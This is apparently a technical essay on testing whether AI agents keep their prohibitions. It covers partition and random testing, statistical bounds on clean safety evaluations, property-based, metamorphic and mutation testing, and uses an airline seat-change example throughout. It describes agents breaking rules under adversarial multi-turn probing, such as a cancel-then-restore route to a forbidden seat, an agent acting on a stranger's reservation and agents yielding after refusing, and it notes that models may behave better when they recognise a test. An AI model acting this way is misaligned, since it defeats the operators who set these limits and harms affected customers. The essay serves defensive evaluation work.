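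The comparison gave random testing and partition testing the same number of tests, n, and measured each method's probability of finding at least one failure. If a random input fails with probability θ, the probability for random testing is 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. Partition testing runs nᵢ tests in each class i, where the failure rate is θᵢ, so its probability is 1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. In the simulated programs, each class had a 2 per cent chance of failing almost always and otherwise failed less than 5 per cent of the time. On average, 32 random tests were as effective as one test from each of 25 classes, even though classes this uniform should favour partition testing. If drawing up the classes takes a lot of work, a tester may do better to run seven more random tests.

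Hamlet and Taylor varied the number, failure rates and uniformity of the classes. Partition testing still did better in this model, but random testing was always at least 80 per cent as effective.

The airline grid from the previous section shows why the gap can be so small. Suppose its 20 combinations, each pairing a way of asking with a route to a changed seat, are equally common, and the agent breaks the prohibition in only one of them. If it does so every time, one test from each combination will certainly find the failure, while 20 random tests will find it with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the agent gives in to only one in ten of the requests in that combination, the probabilities fall to 10 per cent with one test from each combination and 9.5 per cent with random tests, so dividing the tests among classes helps a lot only when one class fails often.

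Hamlet and Taylor found that making classes uniform matters less than focusing them on likely failures. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on routines that an inexperienced programmer wrote, that were changed late, or that a designer feels uneasy about. For the airline, a newly added cancellation tool would qualify.

Hamlet and Taylor calculate that a tester needs about 4.6 million random tests without a failure to be 99 per cent confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses. If one test from each of 100 classes is about as good as 100 random tests, passing all of them gives the same confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 22 uses (their paper gives 1 in 25), and choosing the classes more cleverly can't make up the difference.

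### Dividing the tests among the classes

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, analyzed partition testing mathematically rather than by simulation. They found that it can be better or worse than random testing, depending on how the failures are distributed among the classes.

Suppose 90 per cent of the airline's requests are in English and 10 per cent in Spanish, the agent gives in to 5 per cent of all requests, and the tester can run only ten probes. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure in two cases: the agent gives in to half of the Spanish requests and no English ones, or to one in 18 of the English requests and no Spanish ones.

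| Ten probes | Failures only in Spanish | Failures only in English |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all requests | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Nine English, one Spanish | 50.0% | 40.2% |
| Five English, five Spanish | 96.9% | 24.9% |

An equal split does very well if the tester's suspicion of Spanish is right and badly if it is wrong. The nine-to-one split is never worse than random testing. Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, proved that this holds whenever tests are allocated in proportion to class size. If class i contains a share wᵢ of all inputs and receives nwᵢ tests, the chance of missing every failure is [∏(1 − θᵢ)^wᵢ]ⁿ. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, so the expression in brackets is at most Σwᵢ(1 − θᵢ) = 1 − θ. The chance of a miss is therefore no higher than the (1 − θ)ⁿ of random testing.

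Chen and Yu later proved that proportional allocation is the only one with this guarantee for every program. Because it often requires fractions of a test, Chen and colleagues describe an approximation that gives every class one test, then repeatedly adds a test to whichever class has the fewest for its size. In an experiment on programs with planted errors, a refined version of the method, with equal-sized classes and one test from each, beat random testing by 7.5 per cent on average and by up to 27 per cent.

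Ntafos objected in 1998 that the gains were too small to be worth the trouble. In one of his simulations, going from 100 to 4,000 tests raised the chance of finding a failure from 93 to 99.95 per cent. Chen and colleagues replied that nobody had proposed adding thousands of tests just to make the proportions exact. They added that in safety-critical software such a difference "may mean life and death".

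Proportional allocation also keeps the upper bound valid for the true failure rate. Chen and colleagues, drawing on *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998), define the equivalent failure rate of a set of class-based tests as the rate that would give the same number of random tests the same chance of finding a failure. If the tests find no failures, the result puts an upper bound on this equivalent rate. With proportional allocation, the true rate is never higher than the equivalent rate, so the bound applies to both. With the equal split and failures only in English, the equivalent rate is 2.8 per cent but the true rate is 5 per cent, so an upper bound on the equivalent rate can be too low for the true rate.

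Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to partition testing because they treated each class's failure rate as a fixed number. Testers don't know these rates beforehand, so Gutjahr modelled them as random. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a fault, where k is the number of classes.

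Suppose, as an extreme case, that one of 20 classes contains nearly all requests, and that each class independently has a 1 per cent chance of being one in which the agent always breaks the rule. Twenty random probes would almost all land in the large class, so they would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding a failure. Twenty probes split evenly, one per class, would have an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰). This case resembles the developer's problem more closely than the equal classes of the early simulations do, because most messages to an airline are ordinary questions and the requests that might defeat a restriction are in small, unusual classes.

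Random testing can still be faster than systematic testing if its individual tests take less time. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, imagine an ideal systematic tester who divides the inputs into perfectly uniform classes and never tests a class twice. If each systematic test takes more than about 4.1 times as long as a random one, random testing is still expected to be the first to test classes that together contain 90 per cent of all inputs. But their model assumes that the same input always gives the same result, which is often false for a language model.

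### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Much of the dispute was about which method is more likely to find a failure, but a developer whose tests found none also wants to know how often the agent will break the rule in use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) separate these two aims in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. In debug testing, the tester picks inputs that seem likely to cause failures, so that developers can fix the problems found. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs with the same frequencies as in real use and observes whether failures occur.

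Suppose the software has one fault, which real use triggers with probability q per input and debug testing triggers with probability d. If the fault is fixed when any of T tests fails, the expected failure rate in use is q(1 − d)ᵀ after debug testing and q(1 − q)ᵀ after operational testing. Debug testing therefore leaves the software more reliable whenever d is greater than q. If customers trigger a leak in the airline's restriction once in 1,000 requests, 50 ordinary requests have a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. A skilled tester who triggers it once in ten attempts has a 99.5 per cent chance of exposing it in 50 attempts.

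When there are several faults, debug testing can focus on failures that rarely happen in use and leave the common ones in place. A clean result from the skilled tester also doesn't show how often customers will succeed, because her requests differ from theirs. Operational testing does estimate this rate, but it needs an infeasible number of tests when failures must be extremely rare.

Frankl and colleagues judge a fault only by how often it causes failures, not by how much harm each failure does. Developers usually prohibit something because even one violation would be serious, which favours debug testing as a way to find violations. Chen and colleagues also report a result that accounts for harm. Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos showed in 1993 that a tester gets the best upper bound on the harm from failures, when no test fails, by dividing her tests in proportion to how common each class is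 multiplied by the harm a failure in it would do. A rare request that could cancel other passengers' bookings would then get far more tests than its share of the traffic.

### How large a clean evaluation has to be

Kaur uses the mathematics of clean results to work out what evaluations of language models can establish. The chance that a model with harm rate p produces no harmful output in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which the article calls the false-certification probability. The same expression gives the upper bound.

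AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 per cent chance of passing all of them. The same model has a 73 per cent chance of passing StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. If the harm rate were one in 100, the model would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of passing AdvBench, so a clean result would be strong evidence against a rate that high.

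Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, a harm rate of p and a rate half as high. One clean run of n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ. For AdvBench's 520 prompts and a p of one in 1,000, the multiplier is 0.77, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 44 per cent. This run of clean prompts shifts the odds about as much as the single block in the seat example.

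The table gives the number of independent prompts, all without a harmful response, that Kaur's formulas require at different harm rates.

| Standard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
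| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row applies depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100. The eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Several are large enough to achieve this for a harm rate of one in 100, but none is nearly large enough for a rate of one in 10,000. If a laboratory can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, it cannot halve the odds once the rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur recommends that for harms this rare, developers stop enlarging the test set and rely on other evidence.

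A developer who wants to know whether a prohibition holds at all compares a given leak rate with no leaks, whereas Kaur compares it with half that rate. The developer's comparison needs about half as many probes. For a leak rate of one in 100, she needs 230 blocks to reduce the odds of a leak by a factor of ten, while Kaur's comparison needs 458 for a tenfold reduction.

Comparing two models is harder than checking one. A laboratory needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5 and 1 per cent. In Kaur's simulations, AdvBench detected such a difference 23 per cent of the time.

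### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful response, depending on the harm rates being compared. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, a clean result divides the odds of the higher rate by 1.68, while exactly one harmful response multiplies them by only 1.19. With rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the harmful response is stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds by 1.54 while a clean result divides them by 1.30. If the higher rate is twice the lower, the two results are equally strong when the higher rate is about 0.13 per cent.

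At failure rates above about 0.27 per cent, one failure favours the safer hypothesis. At a rate of 1 per cent, a tester would expect about five harmful responses in 520, so seeing only one suggests that the true rate is lower. One failure divides the odds of the 1 per cent rate by 6.8, and a clean result divides them by 13.7. In Kaur's headline example, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure on a logarithmic scale, and both results favour the safer hypothesis.

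None of this helps a developer who has promised "never", because both of Kaur's hypotheses allow some harmful output, and a single seat change breaks that promise. Kaur similarly argues that if testers can reproduce a harmful response, they have shown that the model is capable of it, and the only remaining doubt is whether they misjudged the response.

### Positive controls and adaptive attackers

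A block is evidence only if the probe would have had a fair chance of succeeding against an unsafe model. Kaur defines q₁ as the probability that a testing procedure gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ as the same probability for an acceptable model. An unsuccessful attempt multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

In Kaur's invented example, an attack works on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, so a single failure divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. A fixed set of prompts that expose a harm rate of one in 1,000 would need about 4,400 clean results to match that. If an attack works on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5, and even five failures in a row lower them less than one failure of the first attack. If a laboratory publishes only how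 often its attack succeeds on unsafe models, readers cannot tell how much a failure should lower the odds.

To measure q₁, a tester needs a positive control, a system she knows will break the prohibition. The airline's tester could make a copy of the FAQ agent that has the update_seat tool and no rule against using it, then send it the same probes. If a seat changes in 12 of 20 runs, she can estimate q₁ at 60 per cent. If no seat changes in any run, the probes are too weak or the seat database is down, and blocks by the real agent are not evidence that the prohibition holds. Kaur notes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

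A positive control can also make a test look better than it is. An agent with no restriction is easier to break than one whose restriction has a small hole, so the 60 per cent is probably too high for the leaks that worry the developer most. Kaur adds that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, in which case the control would overstate how much the test can reveal about that model. Estimating q₀ is even harder, because it requires a model that the tester knows to be acceptable.

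Skilled attackers read each reply and adjust their next attempt, rather than sending a fixed list of prompts. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages, because each message depends on the ones before it. A second trial means starting again with another attacker or another random seed, and with nothing carried over from the first. If all 100 messages failed and a tester counted them separately, she would claim an upper bound of 3 per cent on the success rate. But one unsuccessful campaign supports an upper bound of only 95 per cent on how often such campaigns succeed. Lowering that bound to 5 per cent would take 59 campaigns, all unsuccessful.

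Kaur leaves open whether adaptive attacks could find rare harms in far fewer attempts than the formulas for fixed prompts imply, which would change what a laboratory can afford to certify. Kaur gives an argument for expecting the opposite when a model behaves differently under test, but says it is not a proof.

### Which requests the sample represents

The upper bound applies to the pool the tester drew from. Kaur explains that a clean result on one distribution of prompts sets no limit on the harm rate under another, unless something links the two. The failures could all come from prompts that the test almost never samples but real users send constantly.

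To see how far apart the distributions are, Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 when compared with one another, but only about 0.06 on both when compared with the real messages.

The benchmarks may still be useful for predicting attacks, because the LMSYS messages come from ordinary use and hostile prompts should look different. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, and considers building one a higher priority than adding prompts to the existing sets.

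Kaur also acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that the calculations use assumed harm rates, because published estimates for leading models are scarce. The eight test sets also don't all measure the same thing. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. These problems weaken the exact percentages more than they weaken the conclusion that present test sets are adequate for harms at one in 100 and inadequate at one in 10,000.

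The airline faces the same difficulty in choosing its pool. Chen and colleagues list the usual obstacles to sampling from real use: a new product has no usage records, patterns change over time, and users differ. Last month's messages come mostly from customers who were not trying to get around the prohibition. If the FAQ agent gained its cancellation tool this week, those messages also include no requests from people who know about it. The tester could draw 299 of them, see no forbidden seat change and correctly report an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate for last month's customers. But an attacker who finds one wording that works can send it every time, and the failure rate for that attacker may be close to 100 per cent.

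## The case for property-based testing

In property-based testing, the tester writes down a property that must always hold, and a program generates inputs and searches for one that makes it false. One such counterexample shows that the prohibition does not hold, however unusual the request, so the tester does not need a sample of real customers' messages.

### How QuickCheck searches

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) presents a tool of about 300 lines that does this for Haskell programs. One of the paper's examples is a function that reverses a list.

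1. The tester writes the property. Reversing two joined lists should give the same result as reversing each list and joining them in the opposite order: reverse(xs + ys) = reverse(ys) + reverse(xs).
2. A generator produces random values for xs and ys. The tool includes generators for common types of data, such as numbers and lists, and testers write their own for anything else.
3. QuickCheck evaluates the property on 100 random cases by default, starting with small ones and gradually allowing larger ones.
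4. If the property is false for any case, the tool prints that case. Otherwise it reports that 100 tests passed.

When Claessen and Hughes tried a faulty version of the property, reverse(xs + ys) = reverse(xs) + reverse(ys), the tool refuted it after a single test, with xs = [2] and ys = [−2, 1]. The left side gives [1, −2, 2] and the right side gives [2, 1, −2].

Nobody has to work out the correct reversal of each list, so the computer can check as many lists as time allows. The tianpan.co blog post *Property-Based Testing for LLM Outputs* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the average property-based test caught about 50 times as many planted faults as the average unit test, which checks cases a programmer chose by hand.

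Random counterexamples tend to contain a lot of irrelevant material. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) shows a tree with 31 entries that exposed a fault, although one entry would have been enough. Shrinking reduces such counterexamples to smaller ones. The tester supplies a function that lists smaller variants of a value. The tool tries them in order, moves to the first one that still fails, and repeats this until no variant fails. QuickCheck never backtracks, so it may miss a smaller counterexample that a different choice would have led to. Claessen and Hughes credit an early version of the idea to Andy Gill, a user who added it to QuickCheck while developing his own program library.

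### Three ways to check the airline's rule

To write the airline's prohibition as a property, let B be the set of all combinations of passenger, flight and seat in the booking database. "No seat differs after the conversation" then becomes:

For every starting database and every conversation with the FAQ agent, B after = B before.

The test runs on a private copy of the database, so other people's changes don't count. It ends if the FAQ agent hands the customer to another agent, so the seat-booking agent's permitted changes don't count either.

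Two weaker properties are easier to check. To check "the FAQ agent did not call update_seat", you need only a log of tool calls, and to check "the reply contains a refusal", you need only the reply's text. The table shows how the three properties differ.

| What happens | Seats unchanged | No call to update_seat | Reply contains a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the seat with update_seat, then writes that it cannot change seats | false | false | true |
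| The agent cancels the booking and rebooks the passenger in 14C, adding that it cannot change seats directly | false | true | true |
| The agent calls update_seat while the database is down, then apologises | true | false | true |
| The agent answers a question about free seats | true | true | false |

The refusal check misses both real seat changes and wrongly flags a harmless answer. The log check misses the rebooking but catches the failed call, which would have changed a seat if it had succeeded. The database check misses that call. Running both the log and database checks adds little work.

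Sometimes a tester can see only the agent's replies. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) test agents purely through chat and acknowledge that they cannot detect a fault that never shows in those replies.

Checking only the final state of the database also misses some violations. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In about 60 per cent of the runs in which an agent broke a rule, the final database alone was not enough to detect the violation. In some of these runs the database had not changed, and in others the agent had made a change that would have been allowed if, for example, the customer had confirmed it first. This matters less for the seat rule, because any seat change breaks it, confirmed or not. But an agent that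 moved a passenger to 14C and later moved her back would pass a check of the final state, so it is safer to compare the seats after every turn.

To write the property, the airline also has to decide exactly what to prohibit. Suppose the FAQ agent may cancel bookings and restore a booking that a customer cancelled by mistake. A plain cancellation is allowed, but it removes a seat from B and so violates "B after = B before". The airline could instead require that B after ⊆ B before, meaning that nobody has a seat after the conversation that they did not have at the start. Cancelling a booking satisfies this property, and so does restoring it to the old seat, but restoring it to a new seat doesn't. Cancelling a stranger's booking also satisfies the property, so the airline needs a separate prohibition against that.

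Claessen and Hughes found that their errors split about evenly among generators, properties and programs. They thought the errors in properties were worth finding because each one revealed a misunderstanding of what the program did.

### Why agents need tests of whole sequences

"Cancel my booking" is a permitted request, and "Give me my booking back, but in 14C" does nothing if the customer has not cancelled. The seat changes only if the second message follows the first, so no number of single-message probes can reveal the problem.

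Many rules for agents apply only partway through a conversation. Lin and colleagues describe an airline agent that looks up a booking, reports that the customer may cancel it, and asks for confirmation. A tester has to steer the conversation to that point to find out whether the agent would cancel without a proper confirmation, or give in after refusing. Putting everything into one message can hide the problem. *TurnFlow* (2026) took conversations in which models consistently failed and combined all the customer's facts and requests into a single prompt. The models then solved a substantial share of the cases. In some of the original conversations, a model had recognised a limit at first but gave way as the demands grew.

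In stateful testing, the tool generates sequences of actions instead of single inputs. The tester lists the possible actions, specifies when each is available, and states an invariant, which is a property that must hold after every action. Each sequence starts from a known state. *Property-Based Testing for LLM Systems* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends testing conversations with language models using the stateful mode of Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing.

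Sequences of actions also help a generator produce realistic data. Keles and colleagues compared ways of generating red-black trees, data structures that must obey strict balance rules. All three testing tools missed half of the planted faults when they assembled trees at random and discarded the invalid ones. When the generator built each tree by inserting random entries one at a time, QuickCheck found every fault within a second. Similarly, a randomly filled booking database could contain a passenger who has checked in for a flight she never booked, but a random series of bookings and check-ins produces only states that could occur.

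### A generator and one shrinking run

A generator for the airline could work as follows:

1. Fill a copy of the database by making random bookings, check some passengers in, and pick one passenger as the customer.
2. Choose a length of between one and ten turns.
3. For each turn, draw an action: ask an ordinary question, request a seat, claim that staff have approved the change, cancel, ask for the cancelled booking back, quote somebody else's booking number, or say yes. Only a customer who has cancelled can ask for a booking back.
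4. Choose a language and a tone, and have a language model write the message.
5. Send the message, wait for the agent to finish, and check that B now ⊆ B before.

Suppose that the search produces this conversation with a passenger in seat 22A:

1. She asks about baggage.
2. She asks which seats in row 14 are free.
3. She asks for 14C, and the agent refuses.
4. She says that staff at the desk have approved the move, and the agent refuses again.
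5. She asks in Spanish about meals.
6. She cancels her booking because of a family illness, and the agent cancels it.
7. She asks how long refunds take.
8. She says that she can travel after all and wants her booking back in 14C, and the agent restores it with the new seat.

The property fails after turn 8. To shrink the conversation, the tool leaves out some of the customer's messages, restores the original database, and sends the rest in a new session. It removes large blocks first and then single turns.

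| Replay | Turns sent | Does she get 14C? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | yes |
| 2 | 7, 8 | no |
| 3 | 5, 6 | no |
| 4 | 6, 7, 8 | yes |
| 5 | 6, 8 | yes |
| 6 | 8 | no |
| 7 | 6 | no |

Two turns remain, and removing either one makes the failure disappear. The testing tool can then shorten the wording to "Cancel my booking" and "Give me my booking back, but in 14C." This points the developer to the cause, which is that the restoring tool accepts a new seat number. The refusals in turns 3 and 4 did block those requests, but they had no effect on the route that worked.

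In replays 2 and 6, the customer asks for a cancelled booking that does not exist. Keles and colleagues explain that a shrinker that works separately from the generator can waste time on such invalid candidates. Integrated shrinking instead simplifies the generator's random choices and runs the generator again, so every candidate obeys the generator's rules. In their Haskell tests, they found that separate shrinking was usually faster and about as good at reaching small counterexamples. It may not have the same advantage for agents, because every wasted candidate requires a conversation with a language model.

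Shrinking can also end on a different fault, which MacIver (2017), who wrote Hypothesis, calls bug slippage. If shrinking reduced turn 8 to "Put me in 14C" and the agent obeyed by calling update_seat, the final counterexample would be a single message, and the developer might never learn about the restoring tool. She can prevent this by keeping the original log and accepting only shorter conversations that fail through the same tool as the original.

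### Comparing two runs when nobody knows the right result

Some rules have no simple property to test. Whether the agent should cancel a booking may depend on the fare, the insurance and the customer's reason, and the tester may not know the right answer for a randomly generated customer. Metamorphic testing instead checks the relation between two runs. The tester changes an input in a defined way and states how the output should change, if at all. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains that this can work even when neither output can be automatically checked for correctness.

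*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) presents 191 such relations for language tasks, drawn from a review of 1,024 papers. Some require the output to stay the same, for instance after a paraphrase. Others require it to change. For example, if the tester swaps a parent and a child in a sentence, the family relationship the model reports should reverse. The researchers implemented 36 relations and ran about 560,000 tests on three models.

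Tests of an agent should compare the outcomes of its actions. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) treats two phrasings of a task as equivalent if they should lead to the same end state, regardless of the steps the agent takes or what it writes. Across 20 tasks, one model's success rate fell from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent when Gupta reworded the tasks and added distractions and corrections.

The airline could use these relations:

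- A request in Spanish leaves the database in the same state as the same request in English.
- Adding "your colleague has already approved this" makes no difference.
- Replacing the customer's own booking number with a stranger's turns a permitted cancellation into a refusal.

The third check is necessary because an agent that refuses everything satisfies the first two. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) includes a similar control, with seven changes that preserve a problem's meaning and one that alters it.

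Metamorphic testing is a poor substitute for the seat property. An agent that moves the passenger to 14C in both the English and Spanish runs satisfies the first relation but breaks the prohibition twice. A violated relation also doesn't show which of the two runs was wrong. If the tester can state what must never happen, she should check for that directly and use relations for the rules around it.

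### Searches for broken rules in agents

Quan and colleagues applied much the same approach on a large scale. Their program used language models to extract business rules from each agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and to infer others from general knowledge of the business. It wrote each rule in three parts: the circumstances, the customer's request, and what the agent must or must not do. This produced 551 rules, and 504 of them became tests. For each test, the program set up a database to match the rule's circumstances, and a language model played the customer.

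In the first round, the customer simply made the request and answered the agent's questions. With agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this single plain attempt per rule exposed only 6 broken rules. Two further rounds varied the customer's behaviour using a library of 67 strategies, such as agreeing before the agent had listed the details or narrowly missing a condition, and raised the total to 89. A developer who stopped after the first round would have missed 83 rules that the agents could be led to break.

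The later rounds found more violations mainly because a larger share of runs broke the tested rule, about 11 per cent compared with 1.2 per cent in the first round. The later rounds also had twice as many runs, which explains little of the increase. Choosing strategies at random exposed 84 broken rules, nearly as many as choosing them by what had worked before, so most of the gain came from using varied strategies. On a second model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, the full search found 121 broken rules.

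In one run, a customer named Alice asked the airline agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent did so and charged Bob's credit card. Neither the instructions nor the tool description said that customers may change only their own reservations, and the tool accepted any reservation number. A tester who wrote properties from the written instructions alone would have had none that covered this case.

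Lin and colleagues test an agent without access to its instructions, tools or database. Their program first explores the agent's behaviour through conversation and maps it as steps, such as "asks for confirmation", linked by the customer's actions. One map of an airline agent had 46 steps and 54 links. The program then writes tests for each step. Each test repeats the conversation that leads to the step and then does something unexpected, such as insisting on a cancellation that the agent has just refused. On four agents, the tests covered an average of 39 to 46 distinct checks per agent, and 2 to 7 fewer when they did not target the map's steps.

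The search can extend beyond messages. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) randomly alters the user's input, the descriptions of agents and the order in which the agents start, and favours alterations that lead to new behaviour. In 16 open-source multi-agent applications, it found 56 previously unknown failures of kinds specific to such systems. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) varies both the new request and what an agent remembers from earlier conversations. If the airline's agent remembered its customers, a cancellation on Monday and a request on Friday could together lead it to change a seat.

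### What the generator cannot produce

A search can find only what its generator can produce. If the airline's generator had no action for asking for a cancelled booking back, the search could run for a year without finding the two-turn counterexample.

Even a generator that can produce the right cases may produce too few of them. Claessen and Hughes tested a program that matches two formulas by filling in their variables. Every property passed, but they later found that in over 95 per cent of the cases one formula was just a variable, which makes matching trivial. A better generator cut the trivial cases to between 20 and 25 per cent. They warn that a programmer who doesn't look at how the tests are distributed may get "a false sense of security". The airline's tester should at least count how many conversations included a successful cancellation, because only those could reach the fault.

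Quan and colleagues' results illustrate this limit. Their search missed 20 broken rules on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 25 on Qwen-3.8-Flash that three other testing methods together exposed, even though it had tested all of those rules. Most of these failures arose in long conversations in which the customer pursued several goals, whereas the search tested one rule at a time.

The usual reply is that gaps in a generator are easier to find and fix than gaps in a tester's imagination, because the generator's actions are written down in a list. If someone notices that the list lacks "ask for the booking back", they can add it once, and the tool will combine it with the other actions.

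### Failures that do not repeat

Shrinking assumes that a conversation either always fails or never does. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes the same assumption in delta debugging, a method that repeatedly cuts a failing input into parts and tests what remains. *Chronicle* (2026) explains that this assumption fails for agents because a model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, tools read data that has since changed, and retries alter the number of steps.

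Suppose the agent restores the booking in 14C in only 60 per cent of runs. The shrinking run above depended on three of its replays succeeding. If each were tried only once, all three would succeed just 22 per cent of the time (0.6³). If replay 5 failed by chance, the tool would treat the question about refunds as essential. Trying each replay up to five times reduces the chance of missing a reproducible failure in that replay to about 1 per cent (0.4⁵), but may take up to 35 conversations instead of seven. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), which applies delta debugging to prompts, reruns each successful reduction to verify it.

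Even with repeated runs, when the tool drops a turn, the agent may ask a question that the customer's next scripted message doesn't answer. A simulated customer who adapts would avoid this but add more randomness. Chronicle records a run and replays it with one component changed and everything else fixed. This suits faults in the software around the model, such as the restoring tool, but a recorded reply can't show how the model would respond to a different message.

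If the log and the database show that the FAQ agent moved a passenger to 14C, the prohibition failed, even if nobody can reproduce the move. Randomness makes the cause harder to find, and it also makes a search that finds no failures less convincing.

### When the search finds nothing

QuickCheck's "passed 100 tests" does not prove that a property holds. The upper bounds for random sampling apply only to the mix of conversations the generator produces, and only if the tool does not adapt its tests to earlier results. When Claessen and Hughes designed circuits, they ran QuickCheck to catch obvious errors before using a theorem prover, which took much longer. A developer might be able to do the same for the code that enforces an agent's permissions, but has no comparable way to prove how the model will respond to every message.

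A property can also be wrong. A search that finds no violations then supports the wrong claim, and a counterexample may be a false alarm. Reviewers judged 12 per cent of Quan and colleagues' rules incorrect and confirmed 161 of the 195 violations that the program reported on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) describes a similar check on a coding agent that writes such tests for ordinary software. Reviewers examined 50 alarms from the agent, and 28 were real bugs.

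To judge how much to trust a search that finds no violations, the developer can run the same search on a positive control, here a copy of the agent that she has deliberately given a way to change a seat.

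## The case for mutation testing

Mutation testing extends the idea of a positive control from one broken copy of the system to many. The tester deletes or weakens a single restriction in each copy, then counts how many copies produce different test results from the original. On this view, a passed test is evidence that a restriction holds only if the test would have failed without that restriction.

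### Planted faults and the mutation score

*Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) introduced mutation testing for ordinary programs. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate fault. A test kills the mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original.

Suppose the FAQ agent will change a seat for anyone whose message reaches it, and the only safeguard is a filter that blocks every message containing "change my seat", "switch me", "swap seats", "move me" or "move me to". Deleting one phrase at a time from the original filter produces five mutants. The message "Please change my seat to 14C" kills the mutant that lacks "change my seat", because that mutant lets the message through and the seat changes. It doesn't kill the other four, because they still block "change my seat".

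No message can kill the mutant that lacks "move me to", because any message with that phrase also contains "move me". Testers call this an equivalent mutant: it differs from the original in its text but not in its behaviour. The mutation score leaves such mutants out:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The message about 14C has a mutation score of 1/4. "Hello" makes the filter check all five phrases, so it would give full coverage of the list, but its mutation score is zero.

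*Hints on Test Data Selection* says a mutant may survive either because the tests are too weak to expose the fault or because the mutant is equivalent to the original program. Telling these apart can be hard. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) showed that a procedure that could generate tests to kill every non-equivalent mutant could also decide whether a program and its mutant are equivalent. No procedure can decide that for most programming languages of interest. Somebody therefore has to examine the survivors, and a score that counts equivalent mutants as misses is too low.

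### Why small faults might be enough

Nobody can plant every possible fault, so the method relies on two assumptions. The first is the competent programmer hypothesis, which is that a program is either correct or close to a correct one. Budd and colleagues use it to turn a set of passed tests into a proof. Let P be the program, D the test inputs, and Φ the set of programs close to P. The tests are good enough if they meet two conditions:

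- P gives the right result for every input in D.
- Every program Q in Φ either behaves exactly like P or gives a different result from P on at least one input in D.

If the hypothesis is true, the tests prove P correct by ruling out every nearby alternative. Suppose P were incorrect. Then some Q in Φ would be correct, and so not equivalent to P. By the second condition, D contains an input on which P and Q differ. But both are correct on that input, so they cannot differ there.

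Even the set of nearby programs is usually too large to test. The second assumption, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch all the simple faults will also catch the complicated ones. DeMillo and his co-authors offered it as an empirical principle and had no hope of proving it in general.

Budd and colleagues did prove it for some restricted kinds of program. One is the decision table, a list of rules that each assign actions to a combination of yes-or-no conditions. With n conditions and m rules, killing the simplest mutants takes at most 2nm tests, and under certain assumptions those tests distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. For 20 conditions and ten rules, that is at most 400 tests, compared with about a million to try every combination of conditions.

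The proof requires every rule in a table to lead to a different set of actions. A permission table has only two outcomes, allow and deny, so its rules nearly always share actions. When rules share actions, the result can fail. Budd and colleagues give two different tables that produce the same results on a set of tests, even though those tests kill every mutant of one of the tables.

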